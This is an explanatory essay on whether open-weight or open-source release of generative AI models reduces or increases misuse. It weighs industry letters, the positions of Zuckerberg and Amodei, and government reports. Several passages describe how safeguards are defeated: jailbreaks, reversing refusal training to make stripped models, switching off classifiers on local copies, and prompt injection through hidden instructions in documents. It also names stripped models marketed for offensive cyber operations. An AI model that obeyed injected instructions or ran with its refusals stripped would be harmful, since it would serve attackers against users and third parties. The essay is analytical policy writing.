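# Would making generative AI models open source resolve concerns about malicious attacks and misuse?

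## What an open model is and what the question asks

Generative AI models produce text, images, sound, video or software code in response to a request. The companies, universities and volunteer groups that build them differ in how much they release. Some let the public use a model only through a website or an app. Others publish the model itself, so that anyone can copy it and run it on their own machines, and such a model is commonly called "open source". Generative models can also help with fraud, fake sexual images, propaganda, cyberattacks and weapons work. Developers, governments and researchers disagree about whether publishing models makes that problem better or worse, and some argue that open source would resolve it. Testing that claim first requires some distinctions, because "open source" covers several different practices and people often mix worries about misuse with worries about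 profit and security.

### Weights and the degrees of release

The core of a generative model is a very large set of numbers called weights, which start out more or less random. During training, the developer runs huge quantities of text or images through the model, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. The weights hold whatever the model has learned, so Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, treat them as the part of a model that matters most for governance.

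Training a model costs far more than running it. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by over 100 experts. Running the largest models still takes hardware that few people own. Anyone who has the weights, a short program to apply them and enough computing power can use a model without the developer's help or knowledge. They can also change its behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on data they choose.

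Weights are one of three things a developer can publish. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, list the other two as the datasets and the code. Since a developer can release one and keep the rest, openness comes in degrees. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, proposed a scale of six levels, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a later version with seven:

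| Degree of release | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, beyond reading what the developer publishes about it | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted service | Type requests into a website or app | Midjourney v7 |
| Programming interface (API) | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, on the developer's terms | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
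| Downloadable weights | Copy, run and modify the model | Llama 4 (Meta), R1 (DeepSeek) |
| Weights, code and data, with limits on use | Also study how the model came about; the licence forbids some uses | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Weights, code and data, without limits | The same, for any purpose | OLMo (Ai2) |

A model can move along this scale. Solaiman counts staged release, in which the developer gradually opens access and watches what happens between steps, as a level of its own. Developers can't always follow the plan. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and intended to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

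For misuse, the step to downloadable weights matters more than any other. Before it, every request passes through machines that the developer or a partner controls, but afterwards people can run the model on their own machines. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) draw the line between open and closed models there, regardless of what else the developer publishes, and concede that the division is "reductive, but useful". In their usage, an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, and a closed model is one available only through a controlled service.

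### What "open source" strictly means

The term has a stricter sense. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that has long maintained the accepted definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI. Such a system must let anyone use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. An outsider with only the weights could make little use of those freedoms, so the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

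The developer need not supply all the data, and may provide a detailed description instead. The law often permits training on material that nobody may redistribute, such as medical records, and the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* gives this as the reason for accepting a description. This compromise is still disputed. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reserves the phrase "fully open source AI" for systems whose developers also release the data.

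Even with the compromise, most models called open source don't meet the definition. Volunteers tested it on existing models, and Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because of missing components, a conflicting licence, or both. Meta's Llama models are typical. Meta publishes the weights and the code for running them, but withholds the training code and attaches restrictive licence conditions. Developers may withhold data to protect a competitive advantage or other people's privacy. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) examined download records from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. They found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. By then, open-weight models without such disclosure had overtaken truly open-source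 ones for the first time.

The strict definition also means that open source licences cannot curb misuse by banning harmful uses, because a system must be free to use for any purpose. BigScience, an international research project, released its language model BLOOM under a licence that bans certain harmful uses, so the Open Source Initiative lists it among the models that "would probably pass" with different legal terms. Such bans may not give much protection anyway. Özcan and colleagues mention the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

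A proposal to "open source" a model may mean publishing only the weights or publishing everything needed to rebuild it. The difference matters a lot to a researcher studying where a model's biases come from, who needs the data, but less to someone with bad intentions. Solaiman warns that training code can help people build harmful variants, but both kinds of release include the weights, and a person who already has working weights can skip that work.

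### Safeguards that need control and safeguards that stay in the model

Many of the measures developers use against misuse work only while the developer controls access to the model. A company that runs its own service can check who its customers are, limit how many requests each of them sends, and screen requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. By keeping logs, it can spot a pattern of abuse that no single request would reveal, and then close the account. If somebody finds a way round a filter, the company can fix the filter for all users at once, and in the worst case it can withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that monitoring, automatic classifiers and bans need control over access, and that nobody can apply them to every copy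 of a model whose weights are public.

Other safeguards are built into the weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets them too. The most common is refusal training, in which the developer fine-tunes the model, using examples and human ratings of its answers, until it declines harmful requests. A developer can also filter the training data, leaving out certain virology papers or pictures of naked people, for example, so that the model never acquires an unwanted ability. A related method, "unlearning", tries to suppress an ability the model has already acquired.

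Some of these built-in measures last much better than others. AISI notes that people with access to the weights can often reverse refusal training easily, producing a stripped model, a copy without the trained refusals. Filtering appears to last longer. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, rank it among the most durable defences now available, because a later user cannot restore an ability the model never had. They add that the user can still give the model the missing information when using it. Their judgement carries some weight because the framework was produced jointly by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, which publishes some of the most capable open-weight models.

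Some safeguards belong partly to both groups. A developer can release a filter program with the weights, which will stop careless or casual users, but whoever runs the model can switch it off. Many people also use open-weight models through a hosting company instead of downloading them. The company can screen requests and ban accounts, as the developer of a closed model does, but only for its own customers. Basdevant and colleagues argue on similar grounds that safeguards are better understood as belonging to a whole system than to a model. A customer of a careful host faces filters and monitoring, while someone running a private copy of the same model faces only the safeguards trained into the weights, which they can remove.

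### Who owns a model and how it is released

Arguments about misuse often set commercial AI against open AI, as if these were opposites. They answer different questions. One concerns the developer, which may or may not exist to make a profit. The other concerns the release. All four combinations exist:

| | Closed | Open-weight or fully open |
|---|---|---|
| **For-profit developer** | Midjourney; Anthropic's Claude; OpenAI's GPT-5 | Meta's Llama; DeepSeek's R1; Alibaba's Qwen; OpenAI's gpt-oss; Google's T5 |
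| **Non-profit developer** | OpenAI's GPT-2, as first announced in February 2019 | Ai2's OLMo; EleutherAI's Pythia; BigScience's BLOOM |

A non-profit, which has no shareholders, can also keep a model closed and give misuse as its reason. OpenAI, founded as a non-profit in 2015, did this when it announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion weights, trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI declined to publish the full model's weights, training code or dataset, citing "concerns about malicious applications", among them misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing. It released a much smaller version instead. In March, as Fortune (2019) reported, OpenAI announced a for-profit company that would raise outside capital and be controlled by the non-profit's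 board. Commercial plans may still have played a part in the February decision, since setting up a company takes time.

OpenAI's later releases also ran against the usual expectation. It released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and published the full weights nine months after the first announcement, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By then it had a for-profit arm and a large investment from Microsoft. In August 2025 it released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight models since GPT-2, while still selling access to closed ones. Its commercial arm has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025 but is still controlled by a non-profit foundation, so the two rows of the table are not entirely separate.

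Companies can charge for the use of open models. DeepSeek and Z.AI publish weights and also sell access to the same models on their own servers, while many closed chatbots are free to try. A company can also be cautious about an open release. Tse and colleagues report that before Z.AI published the weights of its GLM-5.3 model in 2026, it cited the risk of harmful use, let vetted security partners test the model, and then widened access in steps.

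The distinction affects what counts as evidence. When a criminal uses a company's chatbot, the case shows that a commercial product can do harm. It is evidence about openness only if we also know how the company released the model and which safeguards were in force.

### Misuse of a model and attacks on a model

The phrase "malicious attacks and misuse" covers two problems. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses a model to harm others or break the law. An attack on a model targets the model itself or the people who rely on it. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an AI assistant follows them when it reads the text on someone else's behalf. Another example is the theft of a closed model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, though its contributors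 doubt that current security would stop the most capable attackers.

A single incident can involve both attack and misuse. In jailbreaking, people phrase requests to get past a model's refusals, attacking its safeguards in order to misuse it. Stealing a closed model's weights in effect gives the thief an open-weight model. Accidents are a separate problem, as when a business fine-tunes a model for innocent reasons and weakens its refusals without noticing.

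Openness may well affect misuse and attacks differently, so someone could consistently believe that open release makes models harder to attack but easier to misuse. Misuse depends on who can get a capable model and whether anyone can stop them. The risk of attacks on models depends largely on whether public access helps outsiders find and fix weaknesses faster than it helps attackers exploit them.

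### Three readings of the claim

"Open source would resolve concerns about misuse" can mean that openness ends misuse or makes it too rare to matter. This is the most literal reading and the easiest to test. A steady record of harm done with open-weight models would refute it, and its defenders need to explain how publishing a model would stop someone who wants to do harm with it.

A more careful version is that openness reduces misuse on balance. Its supporters can grant that criminals use open-weight models, but they argue that the same release lets independent researchers find flaws and gives defenders tools they can run and adapt, and that these gains outweigh the added harm. Case records alone cannot settle this, because the claim depends on what would have happened without the release. Testing it requires estimates of the marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what existing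 models and other tools already allow, and of the harm it helps defenders prevent. Timing matters too, because a developer can open a closed model later, but the risks of released weights spread irreversibly, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) stresses.

It is also possible that openness answers other complaints about AI but leaves misuse unchanged or makes it worse. People complain that a few firms decide what the models may say, outsiders cannot check the firms' claims, customers must send the firms private data, and a supplier can alter or retire a model that others depend on. Kapoor and colleagues credit open models with spreading decision-making power, encouraging competition and innovation, speeding up science and allowing more transparency. They treat misuse separately, as a risk to weigh against those benefits. On this view, someone could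 have good reasons to favour open release and still need another way to address misuse.

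## The view that openness makes AI safer

People who think openness makes AI safer usually accept that criminals will abuse some open models. They argue that closed models also fail, but out of public view, and that publishing a model's weights lets many more people find and fix its faults. Many add that a handful of companies controlling the most capable AI would itself be dangerous.

### The letter of July 2026

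On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to policymakers in Washington. Microsoft coordinated it, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. The first signatories included the chipmaker Nvidia, Meta, IBM, the French developer Mistral, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Hugging Face, and two long-standing open-source software organisations, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Google and OpenAI joined within days, although both offer mostly closed models, as Axios reported in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. By 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories, but Anthropic had not signed.

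The signatories wanted to prevent restrictions on open models. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had released its open-weight model Kimi K3 on 16 July, and *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026) ranked it among the most capable models anywhere. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, reports appeared four days before the letter that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. Most of the letter is about access, competition and American leadership, with two paragraphs on safety.

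The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the weights on release and modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but they oppose a ban. Attackers use advanced AI, they argue, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Closed models are not safe by default either, since "they can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and if everyone relies on a few of them, each becomes a single point of failure. Open weights also let a wide community of researchers study how a model behaves, find its vulnerabilities and develop safeguards.

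The signatories write that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security", and they object to relying *solely* on closed models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared the letter and commented that the world needs both open and closed models. Someone could accept the whole safety passage and still want some models to stay closed. The passage supports the case against banning open weights much more than the idea that opening every model would deal with misuse.

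The point about hidden misuse is only partly right. Outsiders do depend on a company's own reports to learn how criminals use its service, and the company may miss misuse or not disclose it. But the company can at least look for misuse. Publishing a model's weights makes it easier to examine, but the developer usually can't see how people use it, as Kapoor and colleagues point out.

### Earlier statements, and what Meta has done since

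Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* made the same argument before the letter, in 2023, calling openness "an antidote, not a poison". It has more than 1,800 signatories, including the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Yann LeCun, then at Meta. They also conceded that malicious people can abuse open models, but argued that the same is true of proprietary technology and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer.

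They also acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should release open models, so the statement shows wide support only for the general principle. Several of them, including Arvind Narayanan and Stella Biderman, co-wrote Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 paper, which is more cautious and concludes that there was too little research at the time to determine how much open models add to the risk of misuse.

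Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, that open models should be safer because many people can scrutinise them. The essay accompanied the release of Llama 3.1. He also expected wide deployment to help large institutions, which have more computing power, keep small bad actors in check.

Meta has since moved away from that position and partly back. A year later, Zuckerberg warned about the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*. In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark as a proprietary model, which Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described as a clean break from Llama. In August, Zuckerberg promised in an essay, *The Future is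 for Everyone*, to resume releasing "some" open models. The same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop. Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* that Meta also planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market.

The larger release came on 15 October. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta said it had given the model additional safety training because open weights "carry their own considerations". The licence limits commercial use. By then Meta also had a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it is keeping closed. According to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026), Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, cited security and performance as reasons the company generally doesn't open its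 most advanced technology. Commercial motives may also play a part. Still, one of the most prominent advocates of openness now takes extra precautions before an open release, which suggests that openness is not itself a safeguard.

### The scrutiny argument and the software analogy

The comparison with software is the most persuasive part of the case. Open-source programmers publish their code, strangers find and report mistakes, and everyone gets the corrected version. Few people would now call software dangerous merely because its code is public. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) cites estimates that between 76% and 99% of commercial codebases contain open-source components, and attributes this success to the fact that anyone can see how the software works.

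For the same reasoning to work for AI models, outsiders must be able to inspect the model, their inspection must find flaws, somebody must fix those flaws, and the fixes must reach the copies that matter. If any of these steps fails, the scrutiny doesn't protect anyone.

Outsiders can inspect a published model, but less directly than they can inspect a program. A reviewer can read a program's source code, follow what it does with a password, and point to the line that leaks it. A model's billions of weights contain no such line, even for a behavior as basic as refusing requests for malware. Researchers instead run the model on large sets of test questions, look for patterns in its internal activity, or fine-tune copies to see what changes.

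Open weights give researchers far more to work with than a closed service does. Kapoor and colleagues note that some research on security, safety and how models work internally needs the weights. Filters on a closed service can block legitimate studies, such as simulations of online behavior that include toxic speech. Companies also regularly retire closed models, which prevents other researchers from repeating experiments that used them. However, the weights alone do not show what the developer trained the model on or what people do with it after release.

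Public access to code doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it for flaws. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the web relied on, remained in public code until researchers reported it in 2014. Kapoor and colleagues likewise argue that publishing a model's weights makes outside evaluations possible, but that somebody still has to do them.

A harder problem is that much misuse doesn't depend on a flaw in the model. A software vulnerability is a mistake, and fixing it benefits everyone except attackers. But a model that can write a convincing letter for a bank can write one just as convincing for a fraudster impersonating the bank. Attackers and defenders both search software for weaknesses, so Kapoor and colleagues doubt that even the operator of a closed model could reliably tell them apart. Inspection can show that a model has such an ability, but there is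 no bug to remove. Developers can try to remove the ability for everyone or control who uses it, but they give up that control when they publish the weights.

A real fault in a model, such as a refusal that fails when the user changes language, can be repaired, but this is harder than fixing software. A volunteer who finds a software bug can propose a change of a few lines, which the project's maintainers read before accepting it. To correct a model, someone must train it further and then retest it, because the extra training may alter unrelated behaviour. Outsiders who have the weights can do this and publish the result. But Kapoor and colleagues observe that developers of open models generally lack the user feedback and logs that closed services collect, so they learn less about what goes wrong. It is also unclear whether the developer or the user of an open model is responsible for its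 safety.

Open-source software also once lacked established security practices, and developing them took years of organised work. The Linux Foundation credits the security of open-source software to shared tools, open standards, transparent review, coordinated handling of vulnerabilities and a broad community of defenders, and adds that "Openness alone does not guarantee trust". The Foundation has joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched in July 2026, to help bring these practices to AI. This part of the analogy may therefore hold better in future than it does now.

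The analogy fails for misuse because the last condition, that fixes reach the copies that matter, is not met. Zuckerberg writes in the Meta essay that open-source systems are more secure partly because people can "easily upgrade to the latest most secure versions". That is true of a web server, whose operators want the new version because they are the ones at risk. An attacker gains nothing by keeping an old copy of the server software on his own machine. But someone who misuses a model is running it himself. He has no reason to install a version that refuses his requests, and his old copy can still do everything it could before. That copy will lose some of its value as defences improve and better models appear, but the developer cannot recall it. Kapoor and colleagues add that users can pass copies to one another even if the developer objects.

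The scrutiny argument works much better for attacks on models. A hospital that runs an open model wants it to ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents. If researchers find a weakness and the developer fixes it, the hospital will install the new version for the same reason it updates its other software.

Another argument that openness makes AI safer doesn't depend on recalling old copies. If defenders use open models to find and repair holes in ordinary software, attackers have fewer holes to exploit, whichever model they use. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, NVIDIA cites a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which analysed the attack with an open-weight model after closed models had refused to help. This argument concerns whether defenders or attackers benefit more from capable models, and it could be true even if nobody examined the weights.

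### The argument from concentration of power

In his 2026 essay, Zuckerberg relies less on inspection than on what he calls a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer and more efficient than it is today. Similarly, he argues that one person with a superintelligent hacking tool could break into almost anything, but if everyone had the tool, people would use it to harden every system. He concludes that the danger lies in a few people, companies or governments holding the technology, or in AI itself holding power, and that wide distribution is the remedy.

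On misuse, Zuckerberg argues that the police, the military and other defenders will have more computing power than criminals and can therefore get more out of the same models. He is more cautious about biological and chemical weapons, where he sees few precedents. He wants governments to control dangerous physical materials and approve new treatments faster, and he would change strategy if harmful cases began to appear.

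The theory depends on defence keeping pace with attack when both sides have equal tools. Equally good lawyers may well cancel out in a courtroom, because both sides do the same kind of work. Attack and defence may not be so evenly matched in other fields, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, worries that biology strongly favours the attacker. Zuckerberg's plan to change course if harm appears also suits a closed model better than an open one, because a developer that has published weights can only change the next release. He also wants AI companies to help law enforcement identify people who try to misuse their systems, but a company can give little help if it can't see who is running its model.

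Even if Zuckerberg is right that many people should have powerful AI, it doesn't follow that developers should publish weights. Much of his essay describes Meta providing personal assistants to billions of people, with free versions, which a company can do with a closed model. Open weights make people less dependent on the provider, which matters if the provider might abuse its position or cut them off. But Kapoor and colleagues think open models are unlikely to reduce concentration among the companies that supply computing power and specialised chips.

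Platformer, a technology newsletter, objected that Zuckerberg was redefining AI safety as a question of who holds power, instead of whether people can control the systems they build. Concentrated power is still a serious danger, because a government or company with sole control of the best AI could do great harm with it. Openness may directly remedy that kind of misuse, but it does much less to protect people from fraudsters, who don't need sole control of AI to cause harm.

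### The complaints that openness does answer

Openness most clearly helps with problems other than crime. For example, it reduces secrecy, because outsiders who have the weights can run their own tests and publish the results.

Open weights also reduce dependence on one supplier. With a copy of the weights, a business can keep using the version it has tested, and move it to another host if the first one raises its prices. The July letter's signatories emphasize this, as well as customers' control over their own data. A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines, so confidential records never go to an AI company. Meta says that two high-end Apple desktop computers can run Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion weights, so customers no longer need a data centre to do this.

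Kapoor and colleagues note another complaint about closed models, which is that the developer alone decides what the model may say, for every user. Anyone who builds on an open model can set different limits, for example to suit another country's laws or a language the original developer neglected.

None of these complaints is about people using AI to hurt others, and a developer could resolve them all without preventing any scams. In some cases, the feature that resolves the complaint also makes misuse harder to stop. Running a model privately protects a hospital's records, but it also hides a fraudster's requests. Being able to change a model's limits lets a museum discuss violent history, but it also lets someone remove the refusals altogether. A small business can rely on a copy that no supplier can withdraw, but so can a criminal whose account a closed service would have shut.

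Some supporters of open models value openness for its own benefits and treat misuse as a separate problem. Mozilla's *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI* predicts that open-source AI will bring large economic gains at very low cost. It suggests that competition and consumer protection agencies may strongly favour open-source AI, while national security bodies work on malicious use in ways that burden open development as little as possible.

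### Who benefits from the argument

Many of the companies that signed the July letter stand to gain if governments leave open models alone. Axios observed that how a company makes money can help predict its position. Nvidia sells chips, and every additional model people run creates demand for them. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that Mistral and Meta build open models and Hugging Face distributes them, so all three gain if such models spread. Zuckerberg wrote in his 2024 essay that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving Llama away did not undercut its revenue.

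Google and OpenAI fit the pattern less well, since cheap open models compete with the access they sell. But signing the letter didn't commit a company to anything, including publishing a model. The signatories asked policymakers to pay for shared resources and avoid early restrictions.

The letter contains no answer to the charge of self-interest, and its signatories have instead defended the argument on its merits. NVIDIA grants that people can misuse open models and weaken their safeguards, but replies that these risks "do not disappear in closed systems". It calls for strong safeguards, rules against malicious use, rigorous evaluation and rapid repair alongside openness. Some supporters have no models or chips to sell, including many of the academics and campaigners who signed the 2023 statement. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg about the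 importance of open-source AI while calling him "annoyingly out of touch on his best day". *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports Lane's view that only Meta would benefit if everyone came to rely on its systems, however open they were.

The sceptics have commercial interests too. When the letter first appeared, The Next Web noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would each gain if Washington blocked Chinese makers of open models. Anthropic, which still has not signed, earns its revenue from closed models, and cheaper open ones could reduce its profit margins. Amodei replied to the letter that Anthropic does not seek a ban on open weights. He asked for safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and for measures to keep powerful chips from authoritarian governments. He also called for an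 end to industrial-scale distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

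## The view that open release makes misuse worse

Amodei's objections to the July letter are part of a broader case against publishing the weights of the most capable models. Most people who make this case accept that open models are useful to researchers and businesses. They worry that publication can't be undone, and that developers give up nearly every means of stopping misuse, before anyone knows how much misuse there will be.

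### What a developer gives up

If a gang uses a closed AI model to write malicious software, the operator can shut the gang's accounts once it notices. If the gang has instead downloaded a model's weights, it has no account to shut, and it keeps its copy whatever the developer later publishes or deletes. It can also remove the refusals trained into that copy. Hadley (2026) draws the same contrast in *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse of AI models, including models with their refusals removed, and writes that the developer of a closed model "can see who is using it for what".

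These losses compound, because a closed developer still has other defences when a model's refusals fail. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay from February 2026, quotes Amodei's admission that "all models can be jailbroken", which is why Anthropic added a classifier, a separate program that detects and blocks answers about biological weapons. Anyone running an open model on their own hardware can switch such a program off. The essay adds that people can download open models anonymously, so dangerous people have access by default. Its author does not support regulating open-source AI today, and wants people to look for alternatives to regulation before the risks become extreme.

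AISI also treats these losses as permanent and concludes that openly releasing models with dangerous capabilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". It doesn't extend that conclusion to open models in general, and it lists benefits of them such as private hosting and safety research, including some of AISI's own research.

Published weights are hard to withdraw. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai, a website for sharing image generators, announced a ban on models that depict real people, which some users had used to make non-consensual pornography. Other users organised an archive, downloaded the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Civitai had no power to remove these copies.

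The risk from a released model falls when software makers fix the weaknesses it can exploit, and rises when users learn to get more out of it. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate what open models can do, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. A developer therefore has to judge before release both what the model can do now and what strangers may later achieve with it.

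The staged release of GLM-5.3 was Z.ai's last chance to act on such a judgement. The company had specifically trained the model to find security flaws and planned to hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use.

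### Amodei's position and Anthropic's interest

In a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and he thinks the danger is the same whether or not they publish the weights. His second concern includes the use of AI for cyberattacks and biological attacks. Here, he writes that open models "do potentially present a higher risk than closed models", because developers can hardly apply guardrails or monitor use, and cannot withdraw the weights.

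He argues that banning American companies from using Chinese open models would do nothing about this risk, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He would instead require safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover cyber risks, biological risks and alignment risks (the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend). He welcomes industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. In his view, testing should be used to determine whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk. He says testing would need to be global, and thinks China might cooperate at least on preventing biological weapons.

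Amodei also rejects the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely in both cases.

Anthropic earns its money from closed models, so when it did not sign the letter, critics, including the White House AI adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety concerns to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* accuses closed-model companies in general of lobbying to hamper their open rivals. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, repeats an anonymous source's claim, which is not specific to Anthropic, that every three to five months leading AI labs or their allies ask the Trump administration to ban open-weight models.

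Amodei replies that Anthropic has never advocated such a ban. He concedes that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but says that was never his goal. This answers the accusation about a ban, but mandatory testing could also favour Anthropic. If a closed model does badly in a test, its developer can add monitoring or restrict access and then release it. The developer of an open model has fewer remedies, so the same rule could keep more open models than closed ones off the market.

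That advantage would come largely from a real difference between the two kinds of release. AISI, which sells no models, gives much the same account as Amodei of what developers lose. OpenAI signed the July letter, but its president, Greg Brockman, warned in August about open models with cyber skills at or near the highest level, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. OpenAI also earns money from closed models.

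### Stripped models on Hugging Face

Someone who wants a model that doesn't refuse requests can download one that other people have already modified and shared openly. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an investigation for the newsletter Transformer.

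Other counts are similar. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reported in November 2025 that a search for two common labels found about 7,000 models. Both figures are too approximate to show whether the number rose or fell between the two dates. WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, gives a better idea of the trend. It reported in May that the site listed over 6,000 models stripped by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024.

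According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, Hugging Face has no general ban on stripped models, but it prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. The company can remove such content and suspend accounts. Uploaders must also take steps to reduce the risk that people will use their models to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas, which checks the policy automatically, had recorded no change to it by late October 2026.

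Much depends on the word "designed", because a general-purpose model without refusals may write malicious code on request even though whoever removed the refusals may have had another purpose. In one clear case, in early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had marketed it for offensive cyber operations. But Stokel-Walker found other models without refusals from the same uploader still on the site. He also found a GLM-5.3 variant that its makers described as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and said they had tested by generating ransomware. Hugging Face did not respond when he asked why it had removed one such model and not others.

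Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) said the company preferred that users and uploaders resolve conflicts together, with the company "intervening only when necessary". That approach suits a quarrel between two members of the site but is less suitable when someone uses a downloaded model to attack a stranger's computer.

Stricter enforcement might still help, even though copies would survive elsewhere. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove models' safeguards themselves, but he considered that different from offering such models to everyone. Taking them off the best-known site would mostly hinder people without the skill or patience to look further.

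### What the count leaves out

The number of stripped models doesn't show who downloads them or why. One person can upload the same model in several sizes, and some uploads may have hardly any users. Download figures are a better guide to demand. The law firm Akerman, summarising an investigation by the Financial Times and the research group Alice, cites 13 million downloads of more than 3,500 stripped models. But that figure comes from the maker of the tool used to strip the models, and the same person can download a model many times.

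The tool's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the Transformer investigation. He has a stake in that answer, and people don't have to give a reason when they download a model. Woodward calls stripped models "a natural magnet for the bad guys" but accepts that they help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks.

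Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, cite earlier research showing that cybercriminals increasingly run malicious services on uncensored models. They also explain that these models are hard to identify among the huge number on Hugging Face, so a count based on labels may miss some that criminals use and include many that they don't. The count shows that stripped models are easy to get, but it doesn't measure how much harm people do with them.

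### Whether most open models are dangerous

Defenders of open release point out that most open models can't do anything very dangerous. Neither Amodei nor AISI disputes this, and it is a good reason not to ban open weights as a category. But it doesn't address the risk from the few most capable models, which are the ones that worry Amodei and AISI.

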